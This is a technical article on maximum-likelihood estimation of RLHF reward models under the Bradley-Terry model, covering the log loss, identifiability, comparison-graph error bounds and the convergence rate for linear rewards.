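# Maximum-likelihood estimation of reward models from human comparisons, and its statistical guarantees

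## How human comparisons become a loss function

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers instead of a written rule for what makes an answer good. Its central component is the reward model, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which is higher for responses that people tend to prefer. Developers usually fit this function by maximum likelihood, which means choosing, from a class of candidate functions, the one that makes the recorded judgements most probable. To work out how close the fitted scores come to the right ones, and how much data that takes, we first have to establish what can be learned from the data and define "close".

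Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, each a record of a prompt, two responses and which of the two a person preferred, and fit the reward model to them. In the third step the language model (the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians under the same main title, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. They give the objective of the third step as

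$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\tau\,\mathbb{E}_x\,[\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x))\,],$$

where the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the fitted reward is imperfect, and a policy free to move anywhere may arrive at responses that score well without being good.

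### From choices to probabilities

A comparison contains a choice and no score, so the fit needs an assumption that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every item has a positive strength, and that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, so that the score $r$ can take any value, and dividing through by the numerator gives

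$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The formula depends only on the reward gap, the difference between the two rewards. This gap is the logarithm of the odds, so a gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 0.7 means odds of about two to one, and a gap of 3 means odds of about twenty to one.

Choice models in general can also be read as descriptions of behaviour, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains. In this reading, the annotator perceives the reward of each response with a random error and picks whichever response looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), their difference follows the logistic distribution, and the probability of picking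 the first response is exactly $\sigma$ of the reward gap. Other error distributions lead to other formulas, few of them as convenient. Critics doubt that people choose this way at all.

### The log loss

Take $n$ comparisons, and in each of them write $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the rejected one, and $d_i = r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})$ for the reward gap. If the choices are independent of one another once the prompts and responses are fixed, the probability of the whole record is the product of the $\sigma(d_i)$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging and changing the sign turns a quantity to maximize into one to minimize:

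$$L(r)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma(d_i)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big(1+e^{-d_i}\big).$$

This is the log loss. The maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE) is the reward function in the allowed class that minimizes it. Both forms appear in the literature, and they are the same function.

Lambert warns that the logarithm must be taken before averaging, since maximizing the average predicted probability is a different objective. If 70 percent of people prefer the first of two responses and the model gives that preference probability $p$, the average probability it assigns to their choices is $0.7p+0.3(1-p)$. Maximizing this average gives $p=1$, which is overconfident. Maximum likelihood minimizes the log loss instead, which gives the true frequency, $p=0.7$.

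When the reward is linear, $r(x,y)=\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$ for some feature vector $\phi$, the gap equals $\eta^\top[\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)]$. Liu and colleagues note that the fit is then an ordinary logistic regression on differences of features. It has no intercept, because swapping the two responses must swap their probabilities. With a neural network, the gap is a more complicated function of the parameters, but it determines the probability and the loss in the same way.

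Suppose the preferred response in a comparison scores 1.2 and the rejected one scores 0.5. The gap is 0.7, so the predicted probability of the recorded choice is $\sigma(0.7)=0.668$ and the loss is $-\log 0.668=0.403$. If the annotator had chosen the other response, the loss would have been 1.103. A model with no information, which gives every response the same score, predicts 0.5 for every comparison and has a loss of $\log 2=0.693$.

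The gradient shows what training does with such a record. For a single comparison with gap $d$,

$$\nabla_\theta L=-\,\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. A step downhill widens the gap in favour of the preferred response, and the comparison pulls with a weight of one minus the predicted probability of the recorded choice. In the example that weight is 0.332. For a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a gap of 3 it falls to 0.047, and for a pair misranked by the same amount it is 0.953. The MLE is a point where these pulls cancel. If ten annotators compare the same two responses and seven prefer the first, seven comparisons pull the gap up with weight $1-p$ and three pull it down with weight $p$. They balance when $7(1-p)=3p$, that is at $p=0.7$ and a gap of 0.85.

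### The network behind the score

Developers normally build a reward model by replacing the next-token prediction layer of a pretrained language model with a linear layer that has a single output. The network takes the prompt and response as input, and the new layer converts its internal representation at the last token, a vector $h(x,y)$, into the score $r(x,y)=w^\top h(x,y)+b$. In LLaMA 7B, this vector has 4,096 entries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a size range of 350 million to 70 billion parameters, with larger models generally doing better on new data. Training adjusts the whole network, usually in a single pass over the comparisons, so the features $h(x,y)$ change during training, whereas the logistic regression above treats them as fixed.

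With this architecture, the size of the update from a comparison also depends on the distance between the representations of the two responses. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) calculated in *When Distance Distracts* that the gradient on the final weights $w$ has length $(1-\sigma(d))\,\|h_w-h_l\|$, where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the two representations. Two programs that differ in one faulty line have nearly the same representation, so comparing them changes the network little even when the model ranks them wrongly. The researchers also grouped pairs from RewardBench, a public test set for reward models, so that each group had nearly equal prediction error, and found that gradients still grew with the distance. The reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest updates.

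The proposed remedy weights each comparison inversely to the distance. With base models of two to three billion parameters, it improved accuracy in the reasoning category by more than five percent in some settings. The weights depend on the pair but not on which response won, so if the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the true reward gaps still minimize the expected loss. The gain therefore presumably comes from how training proceeds or how a limited network allocates its capacity.

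### What comparisons cannot determine

The reward is not fully identifiable, because even unlimited comparisons cannot distinguish $r(x,y)$ from $r(x,y)+f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is any function of the prompt alone. Adding $f(x)$ changes the rewards of both responses to a prompt by the same amount, so the factor $e^{f(x)}$ cancels from the Bradley-Terry formula and every choice probability stays the same. For example, the bias $b$ in the final layer cancels from every reward gap and receives no gradient from the log loss.

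This shift does no harm in the third step of RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a method for training the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, proves that two rewards differing only by a shift $f(x)$ lead to the same optimal policy, because $f(x)$ adds the same amount to the expected reward whatever the policy does with the prompt. The shift does matter when comparing scores across prompts. A response that scores 3 on one question need not be better than a response that scores 1 on another, because the difference in level comes from the network's starting point and from the parameters that prompts share, and the comparisons contain no evidence about it.

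A unique answer requires a normalization, such as making the rewards of the responses to each prompt sum to zero. In practice, developers may only subtract one constant from all rewards so that a set of reference answers averages zero, which leaves the reward level of each prompt arbitrary. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) observes that a class of reward functions can reproduce the true choice probabilities without containing the true reward, provided it contains a shifted copy.

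The unit of reward is also a convention. Some choice models multiply the rewards by a rationality coefficient $\beta$, which is high for annotators who nearly always pick the better response and low for those who choose almost at random. The data determine only the product of $\beta$ and the reward, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that estimating $\beta$ itself requires a calibration task with known rewards. The usual reward model sets $\beta=1$, so noisier annotators produce smaller fitted reward differences.

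Comparisons leave more undetermined when the reward model is richer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a Gaussian variant in which every response has a mean reward and a standard deviation, and comparisons alone do not identify these two functions. The paper proves that both can be identified from absolute judgements, provided we know, for each response, the probability that its quality exceeds each of two fixed thresholds.

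### Four ways to measure the error

Let $r^*$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the estimate. Comparisons determine the reward only up to an additive shift, so $\hat r-r^*$ is not a sensible measure of error, and papers use four other quantities instead.

- *Error in reward gaps*: the difference between the estimated and the true gap, averaged in absolute value or squared over some distribution of pairs.
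- *Error in predicted probabilities*: the same comparison after both gaps have passed through $\sigma$.
- *Held-out accuracy*: the share of comparisons outside the training data in which the preferred response gets the higher score.
- *Regret*: the true reward lost by choosing responses with $\hat r$ where $r^*$ would have chosen better.

A small gap error guarantees a small probability error, since the slope of $\sigma$ never exceeds one quarter. But when one response is strongly preferred, a large gap error can produce only a small probability error. Gaps of 5 and 8, for example, correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.9997, which take a very large sample to tell apart. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the gap. Regret depends mostly on the responses with the highest rewards and on which responses the policy can produce.

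Suppose three responses to one prompt have true rewards 2, 0 and −1. The table shows how three faulty reward models perform on all three pairs of responses. Accuracy is the share of pairs a model ranks in their true order, which keeps label noise out of the example. Regret is the true reward lost by returning the response the model scores highest.

| Estimated rewards | Mean gap error | Mean probability error | Accuracy | Regret |
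|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, 0 (lower two exchanged) | 1.33 | 0.20 | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| 0, 2, −1 (upper two exchanged) | 2.67 | 0.40 | 2 of 3 | 2 |
| 0.2, 0, −0.1 (all divided by ten) | 1.80 | 0.31 | 3 of 3 | 0 |

The first two models have equal accuracy but very different regret. The third has perfect accuracy, yet its gaps and probabilities are worse than the first model's.

Experiments with language models also show that a reward model's accuracy only loosely predicts regret. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and treated each in turn as the true reward for the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and their measure of regret was 0.75 when the policy picked the best of several sampled responses, and 0.61 when it trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.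 Models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different regret. Random flips are a mild kind of error, so these correlations may well overstate how reliably accuracy predicts regret.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same split between selecting responses and training policies on practical tasks. Across 113 reward models, accuracy on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the results of picking the best of 16 responses. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, those with benchmark scores anywhere from about 50 to 68 led to similarly good policies, but results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from different prompts.

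Part of the explanation is that reinforcement learning uses the size of the gaps between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write, training is slow no matter how accurately the model ranks them. The time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, but their experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters agree with the result.

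Calculating gap error, probability error or regret requires the true reward, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that developers mostly use reward models where they don't have it. They can still calculate accuracy and log loss on held-out comparisons. Log loss is closer to probability error, but its lowest possible value depends on how random people's choices are. If people prefer the first response in the worked example with probability 0.668, a model with exactly the right scores has an average loss of 0.635 on that pair, compared with 0.693 for a model that gives each response a probability of 0.5.

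## Ranking a fixed list of items: the classical guarantees

The theory of maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model is most complete in a setting simpler than reward modelling, where the list of items is short and fixed, each item has its own score, and every item is compared many times. Public chatbot leaderboards come close to this. People read two models' answers to the same prompt, and their choice counts as a win for one model over the other. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes a leaderboard where 130 models had collected 1.7 million comparisons, so the average model had taken part in more than 26,000.

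Let $N$ be the number of items, $r_1,\dots,r_N$ their true scores and $n$ the total number of comparisons. The model determines the scores only up to an additive constant, so we require them to sum to zero. The guarantees below assume that the Bradley-Terry model is true, that the comparison results are independent, and that the choice of which items to compare does not depend on how good the items are. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out the last assumption in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*.

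### When a finite estimate exists

Setting the derivative of the log loss to zero gives one equation per item. If $w_{ij}$ counts the wins of item $i$ over item $j$, and $m_{ij}$ counts all comparisons between the two, the estimated scores satisfy

$$\sum_j w_{ij}=\sum_j m_{ij}\,\sigma(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)\qquad\text{for every } i.$$

Each item's actual number of wins equals the number that the fitted model predicts. An item that has won all its comparisons cannot meet this condition, because a finite score always implies some chance of losing. Its estimated score therefore grows without limit.

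In 1929, long before Bradley and Terry, Ernst Zermelo used the model and found the exact condition that rules this out. Lester Ford also found it in 1957. For every way of dividing the items into two non-empty groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) restates this as requiring a path from every item to every other on which each item has beaten the next.

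To see why the condition is necessary, suppose no item in group A has ever lost to an item in group B. Raising every score in A by the same amount preserves the gaps within each group and makes every recorded win of A over B more probable, so the log loss keeps falling and never reaches a minimum. If no item in A has been compared with an item in B, the loss stays flat, and the data contain no information about the groups' relative level. When the condition holds, moving any scores apart without limit drives the probability of at least one recorded win to zero. The loss therefore eventually rises in every direction, so it has a minimum, which is unique because the loss is strictly convex.

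If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, once each, the condition holds and the three estimated scores are equal. If A had beaten both B and C, no finite estimate would exist. Small samples often fail the condition. Ten comparisons between two items all go the same way about 3 percent of the time when the true win probability is 0.7, and about 60 percent of the time when it is 0.95.

### Consistency and the standard error

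With a fixed number of items, the MLE is consistent if the comparisons connect all the items, directly or through others, and the number of comparisons grows without limit for every pair that is compared. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) gives this as the classical starting point. By the law of large numbers, one item's share of wins over another approaches its true probability of winning, so the log-odds of that share approach the true reward gap. The gap between two items that are never compared is the sum of the gaps along a path of compared pairs between them.

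The MLE is also asymptotically normal, which means that for large samples its errors follow a bell curve of known width. Two items are enough to show where the width comes from. After $m$ comparisons, the share of wins has variance $p(1-p)/m$, where $p$ is the true win probability. The estimated gap is the log-odds of that share, and the log-odds curve has slope $1/(p(1-p))$ at $p$. Multiplying the variance by the square of the slope gives

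$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r_1-\hat r_2)\approx\frac{1}{m\,p(1-p)}.$$

If one item beats another seven times out of ten, the estimated gap between them is $\ln(7/3)=0.85$. Setting $p=0.7$ gives a standard error of $1/\sqrt{2.1}=0.69$, so a 95 percent interval for the gap runs from −0.51 to 2.20. The corresponding interval for the probability that the item with more wins beats the other runs from 38 to 90 percent. With a hundred times as much data, 700 wins to 300, the estimated gap is the same but the standard error is ten times smaller, at 0.07, and the interval for the win probability narrows to between 67 and 73 percent.

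Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, the gap between two items takes more comparisons to measure when the pair is lopsided. The factor is 0.25 for evenly matched items and 0.045 at a gap of 3, so measuring a gap of 3 takes five and a half times as many comparisons as measuring an even pair to the same precision. A gap of 5 takes almost 38 times as many.

### The comparison graph

With more than two items, comparisons with other items also help to estimate the gap between a pair. How much they help depends on the comparison graph, in which each item is a point and a line joins any two items that have been compared. Han and colleagues use an analogy to electrical networks. Each line is a wire with conductance $m_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$, where $m_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that $i$ beats $j$. The large-sample variance of an estimated gap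 is then the effective resistance between the two items, which is the resistance a meter would measure between their points in the whole network.

If three items are evenly matched and judges compare A with B 100 times and B with C 100 times, each compared pair acts as a wire with conductance 25 and resistance 0.04. Resistances in series add, so the estimated gap between A and C has variance 0.08 and standard error 0.28, even though no judge has compared them directly. Another 100 comparisons, this time between A and C, add a parallel wire, which lowers the variance to 0.027 and the standard error to 0.16.

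The Laplacian matrix $L$ records the whole graph at once. Its entry for two different items is minus the share of the $n$ comparisons that involve that pair, and its diagonal entries make every row sum to zero. If $v$ is the vector of errors in the scores, then

$$v^\top L\,v=\sum_{i<j}\frac{m_{ij}}{n}\,(v_i-v_j)^2,$$

which is the squared error in reward gaps, averaged over the comparisons in the data. The smallest eigenvalue of $L$ is always zero, because a common shift of all scores changes no gap. The next one, $\lambda_2$, measures how well the graph hangs together. It is zero when the graph falls into separate parts and small when only a few comparisons hold the parts together.

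Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) used the Laplacian in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* to find the minimax error, the smallest worst-case error that any method of estimation can achieve. For the average squared gap error $v^\top L v$ it is of order $N/n$ for every connected graph. For the sum of squared errors in the scores themselves, the graph matters:

$$c_1\,\frac{N^2}{n}\;\le\;\text{minimax error}\;\le\;c_2\,\frac{N}{\lambda_2\,n}.$$

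Maximum likelihood achieves the upper bound. The two bounds have the same order when $\lambda_2$ is close to its maximum possible value, $2/(N-1)$, and the MLE is then optimal up to a constant factor.

The table shows these results for 100 evenly matched items and 10,000 comparisons, divided equally among the pairs that are compared. The standard errors follow from the resistance rule, and the last column gives the orders that Shah and colleagues derived for the sum of squared errors.

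| Who meets whom | Comparisons per pair | Standard error of a gap | Order of the total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item meets every other | 2 | 0.20 | $N^2/n$ |
| All items meet one common opponent | 101 | 0.28, between two of the others | $N^2/n$ |
| Two groups of 50, with one pair linking them | 4 | 1.03, across the groups | $N^3/n$ to $N^4/n$ |
| Each item meets only its neighbours in a line | 101 | 1.98, between the two ends | $N^3/n$ to $N^4/n$ |

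All four schedules use the same number of comparisons, yet the largest standard error is ten times the smallest. The linked groups are also connected by only four comparisons, and in one case out of eight the same side wins all four, so no finite estimate exists. The researchers also showed that a well-mixed graph in which each item has a small, fixed number of opponents achieves the order $N^2/n$ without comparing every pair. Covering every pair linked in this graph takes only a few comparisons per item, while a full round robin takes $N(N-1)/2$ in total, so they recommend the graph when few comparisons are available.

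These bounds assume that every true score lies between $-B$ and $B$ for a known $B$. Without this limit the worst-case error is infinite, because one cannot distinguish a very large gap between scores from an even larger one with a sample of fixed size. Bong and Rinaldo observe that the assumption also changes the estimator. Shah and colleagues minimize the log loss only over scores within the limit, so their estimate exists even when Zermelo and Ford's condition fails. Bong and Rinaldo consider a known $B$ unrealistic in many applications and derive error bounds that don't require it.

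If the 130 chatbots on the leaderboard were evenly matched and all pairs met equally often, then with 1.7 million comparisons the estimated gap between two chatbots' scores would typically have a standard error of about 0.017, which is less than half a percentage point of win probability. The standard error is larger when some pairs meet more often than others or when one chatbot in a pair usually wins. More data cannot remove errors caused by the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions. The model describes the 8,385 win probabilities among 130 chatbots with 129 free parameters, and it cannot reproduce cyclic preferences, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

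### Lists that grow with the data

Classical theory keeps the number of items $N$ fixed while the number of comparisons grows. If $N$ grows too, each new item adds an unknown parameter, so the standard large-sample argument no longer applies directly. The stronger aim is then uniform consistency, which requires the largest error in any estimated score gap to go to zero.

Fang and colleagues trace how the number of comparisons needed for uniform consistency has fallen. Simons and Yao proved uniform consistency in 1999 for schedules that compare every pair, which requires about $N^2/2$ comparisons. In 2020 Ruijian Han and other co-authors extended the result to random schedules that include each pair with probability of order $(\log N)^3/N$, for a total of order $N(\log N)^3$ comparisons. A 2019 proof had already shown that order $N\log N$ is enough for a regularized estimate, which penalizes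 large scores. In 2022 Chen, Gao and Zhang proved that the same order is enough for the plain MLE. Sun and colleagues give $N(\log N)^3$ as the best known requirement, but the 2022 result had already improved on it.

Random schedules need at least order $N\log N$ comparisons, because with fewer, some items would probably have none. Planning the schedule does not help much. Suppose that $N$ evenly matched items take part in $k$ comparisons each. An item wins all of them with probability $2^{-k}$, so the expected number of unbeaten items is $N/2^k$, which falls below one only when $k$ exceeds $\log_2 N$. A finite estimate for every item therefore takes roughly $\tfrac12 N\log_2 N$ comparisons under any schedule. Bong and Rinaldo proved a matching guarantee. They weight each pair in the Laplacian by $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$, which gives the Fisher information matrix, and show that if its second-smallest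 eigenvalue is at least $2(\log N)/n$, the condition for a finite estimate fails with probability at most $2/\sqrt N$. For well-connected graphs and scores within a fixed range, order $N\log N$ comparisons are enough to meet this eigenvalue bound.

Most of these results need schedules that treat all items roughly alike. The theorem of Han and colleagues drops this requirement. If the best and worst items stay within a fixed distance of each other and $n\lambda_2$ grows faster than $(\log N)^2$, then with high probability all gaps satisfy, up to a constant factor,

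$$\big|(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)-(r_i-r_j)\big|\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{R_{ij}\log N}+\frac{(\log N)^2}{n\,\lambda_2},$$

where $R_{ij}$ is the effective resistance between the two items. In a well-connected graph where no pair meets more than once, $R_{ij}$ is close to the sum of the reciprocals of the two items' numbers of comparisons, apart from a factor that depends on the range of scores. The precision of a gap then depends mainly on how often judges have compared those two items with anything. The remaining term reflects the connectivity of the whole graph, and when it is small enough beside $\sqrt{R_{ij}}$, the estimated gap is also asymptotically normal.

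### One comparison per response

In reward modelling the items are responses to prompts, and nearly every response appears in a single comparison. Sun and colleagues point out that $N$ responses therefore have about $N/2$ comparisons. HH-RLHF, a public dataset of judgements about how helpful and harmless responses are, follows this pattern. The table compares Fang and colleagues' counts for this dataset with the leaderboard from Sun and colleagues.

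| | Chatbot leaderboard | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 130 models | 320,000 responses |
| Comparisons | 1.7 million | 160,000 |
| Comparisons per item | over 26,000 | 1 |
| Comparisons for a random schedule to reach every item | about 320 | about 2 million |
| Comparison graph | well connected | separate pairs |
| Purpose | ranking the listed models | scoring new responses |

The graph of such a dataset consists of thousands of unconnected lines, so $\lambda_2$ is zero and none of the bounds above applies. Within each pair, one response has won once and never lost, which violates Zermelo and Ford's condition, and fitting a separate score to every response would make every estimated gap infinite. Asking more annotators about the same pairs would improve the estimated gaps within pairs but would not connect the pairs to each other. UltraFeedback has four responses to each of 64,000 prompts,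 so its groups of connected responses are larger, but there are still no connections between groups. Sun and colleagues argue for comparing responses to different prompts, but this would not connect the graph either if each response were compared only once.

Separate scores would be of little use for a reward model, which has to score responses that the policy has not yet written. The score can instead be predicted from an item's features, as sports analysts predict a new team's strength from its line-up or funding. Springall (1973) gave the Bradley-Terry model this form by writing the score as a weighted sum of features. In a reward model, the features are the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response. All comparisons are then used to estimate the same weights, so a disconnected graph no longer prevents estimation by itself. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with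 Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses the linear case, where a matrix built from the feature differences replaces the Laplacian and the number of unknowns no longer grows with the number of responses.

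## Linear rewards on fixed features: how fast the estimate converges

For a linear reward $r(x,y)=\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$ with $d$ features, Zhu and colleagues proved that the maximum-likelihood estimate of the weights $\eta$ has an error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ after $n$ comparisons. This rate does not depend on the number of responses, so it holds even when every response appears only once.

The result, Lemma 3.1 in their paper, rests on three assumptions.

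- *Known features*: the true reward is exactly linear in $\phi$, training leaves $\phi$ unchanged, and no feature vector is longer than a constant $L$.
- *Bounded weights*: the true weight vector $\eta^*$ has length at most $B$, and the estimate $\hat\eta$ minimizes the log loss only among vectors within this limit, so a finite estimate always exists.
- *Bradley-Terry labels*: given the pairs, the choices are independent, and each has the probability that the true reward gap implies.

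The lemma also requires the weights to sum to zero. This condition removes the arbitrary shift when every item has its own weight, but it has no particular meaning for network features, and the proof does not use it. Developers may choose the pairs in any way that does not depend on the labels, and the two responses in a pair may answer different prompts. The first assumption, that the features are fixed, is the furthest from practice, since developers usually train the features along with the weights.

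### The error that the lemma bounds

Let $z_i$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in comparison $i$, and let $v=\hat\eta-\eta^*$ be the error in the weights. The error in the estimated reward gap for that pair is then $v^\top z_i$. The lemma measures $v$ with the matrix of feature differences,

$$\|v\|_\Sigma=\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma\,v}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (v^\top z_i)^2},\qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top,$$

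which is the root mean square of the gap errors over the pairs in the data. If every item has a feature of its own, $\Sigma$ is the Laplacian matrix of the comparison graph, and the lemma covers the fixed list as a special case.

This norm does not measure errors in directions where the compared responses never differ. Suppose $\phi$ has two entries, one for accuracy and one for length, and both responses in every pair are equally long. The second entry of every $z_i$ is then zero, so the weight on length has no effect on the log loss or on $\|v\|_\Sigma$. The norm can be tiny even when the estimated weight on length is badly wrong, and the model can then misrank responses of different lengths.

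For a new pair with feature difference $z$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$|v^\top z|\;\le\;\|v\|_\Sigma\,\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z}.$$

The last factor measures how unusual the pair is compared with the data, and it becomes infinite in any direction that the comparisons don't cover. A policy that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward can therefore keep losing reward no matter how large $n$ becomes. The factor is large even for ordinary pairs, because the average of $z_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}z_i$ over the training pairs is exactly $d$. With 4,096 features, the guarantee for one typical pair is 64 times weaker than the guarantee for the average error over the training pairs.

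Choosing pairs carefully limits this factor. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking people next about the pair for which it is largest. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) estimates household costs in electricity markets from the same kind of comparisons. It uses a D-optimal design, which maximizes the determinant of $\Sigma$. By a 1960 theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz, $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ is at most $d$ for every possible pair under an ideal design of this kind. But the paper's guarantee applies only after $d(d+1)/2$ comparisons, which is 8.4 million for 4,096 features.

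### Why the bound holds

The proof compares the log loss $\ell(\eta)$ at the estimated and true weights. If the loss has a small slope at the true weights and curves upwards strongly enough around them, its minimum must be close to them.

The curvature comes first. The second derivative of the loss in a direction $u$ is

$$u^\top\nabla^2\ell(\eta)\,u=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\,(u^\top z_i)^2,\qquad p_i=\sigma(\eta^\top z_i).$$

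Each comparison contributes in proportion to $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is 0.25 at even odds and falls as the gap grows. Two feature vectors of length at most $L$ differ by a vector of length at most $2L$, so no permitted gap exceeds $2LB$. The weight $p_i(1-p_i)$ therefore never falls below its value at that gap,

$$\gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB}},$$

and the curvature in direction $u$ is at least $\gamma\|u\|_\Sigma^2$.

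Next comes the slope at the true weights. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the annotator preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. The gradient is

$$g=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i-p_i^*)\,z_i,$$

where $p_i^*$ is the true probability. Each term has mean zero, because a label deviates from its own probability only by chance. The terms are independent, so they largely cancel. If $\Sigma$ has an inverse, the expected value of $g^\top\Sigma^{-1}g$ is

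$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n p_i^*(1-p_i^*)\,z_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}z_i\;\le\;\frac{d}{4n}.$$

A standard inequality for random quadratic forms then shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the quantity itself stays below a constant times $(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$.

The two facts combine because the true weights lie within the limit $B$, so the loss at the estimate is no higher than the loss at the truth. Expanding the loss around $\eta^*$ gives

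$$0\;\ge\;\ell(\hat\eta)-\ell(\eta^*)\;\ge\;g^\top v+\frac{\gamma}{2}\|v\|_\Sigma^2.$$

By Cauchy-Schwarz, $-g^\top v$ is at most $\sqrt{g^\top\Sigma^{-1}g}$ times $\|v\|_\Sigma$. Dividing by $\|v\|_\Sigma$ leaves the result,

$$\|\hat\eta-\eta^*\|_\Sigma\;\le\;\frac{2}{\gamma}\sqrt{g^\top\Sigma^{-1}g}\;\le\;\frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Zhu and colleagues do not specify the constant $C$. The calculation above shows that the root mean square error over repeated datasets is at most $\sqrt{d/n}/\gamma$, which is a constant of one.

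When $\Sigma$ has no inverse, Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix to it, which adds a term $\lambda B^2$ under the square root. This term reflects only the fact that both weight vectors have length at most $B$, not any evidence about directions the comparisons don't cover.

### No method has a better rate

A simple design shows where $\sqrt{d/n}$ comes from. Suppose the $n$ comparisons are split equally among $d$ kinds, each of which informs a different single weight. For evenly matched pairs, the variance formula for two items gives each gap a variance of about $4d/n$, so the standard error is about $2\sqrt{d/n}$. This error comes from the limited information in the labels, so changing the estimation method would not remove it.

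For the lower bound on estimation error, Zhu and colleagues refer to Shah and colleagues' argument for a fixed list of items. A list of $N$ items corresponds to $d=N$ features, so the minimax rate of $N/n$ for the average squared gap error becomes $d/n$.

Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ for regret. They construct $d/3$ prompts, each with two candidates for the best response whose rewards are so close that no method can reliably identify the better one from the available comparisons. Any method therefore chooses wrongly on a substantial share of the prompts in at least one version of the problem. The upper and lower bounds depend on $d$ and $n$ in the same way, but the lower bound lacks the factor $1/\gamma$ because the construction uses small rewards.

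### What the bound comes to in numbers

The printed lemma has $LB$ in the formula for $\gamma$, but its proof has $2LB$. The proof is right, since the difference between two feature vectors can be twice as long as either. The same paper's theorems on rankings split into pairs and on nonlinear rewards also have $2LB$. Because this quantity is in an exponent, the correction raises $1/\gamma$ from 5.1 to 9.5 when $LB=1$, and from 150 to about 22,000 when $LB=5$.

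For a network with $d=4{,}096$ features and a dataset of $n=50{,}000$ comparisons, $\sqrt{d/n}=0.29$. With $LB=1$, the printed formula would give a bound of about 1.5 before constants, and the corrected one gives 2.7. No true gap exceeds $2LB=2$, so an estimate that ignores the data and sets every gap to zero is never wrong by more than 2, which is a tighter guarantee than the corrected bound.

Part of the trouble is the proof. It combines the largest possible noise in the labels with the smallest possible curvature, although both depend on the same quantity $p(1-p)$. A near-certain comparison adds little curvature, but its label is also hardly random. Landolt and colleagues restate a 2025 bound by Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour that replaces $1/\gamma$ with its square root, at the price of a logarithmic factor:

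$$\|\hat\eta-\eta^*\|_\Sigma\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{\gamma n}\Big[d\,\log\frac{4eLB(n-1)}{d}+\log\frac1\delta\Big]}.$$

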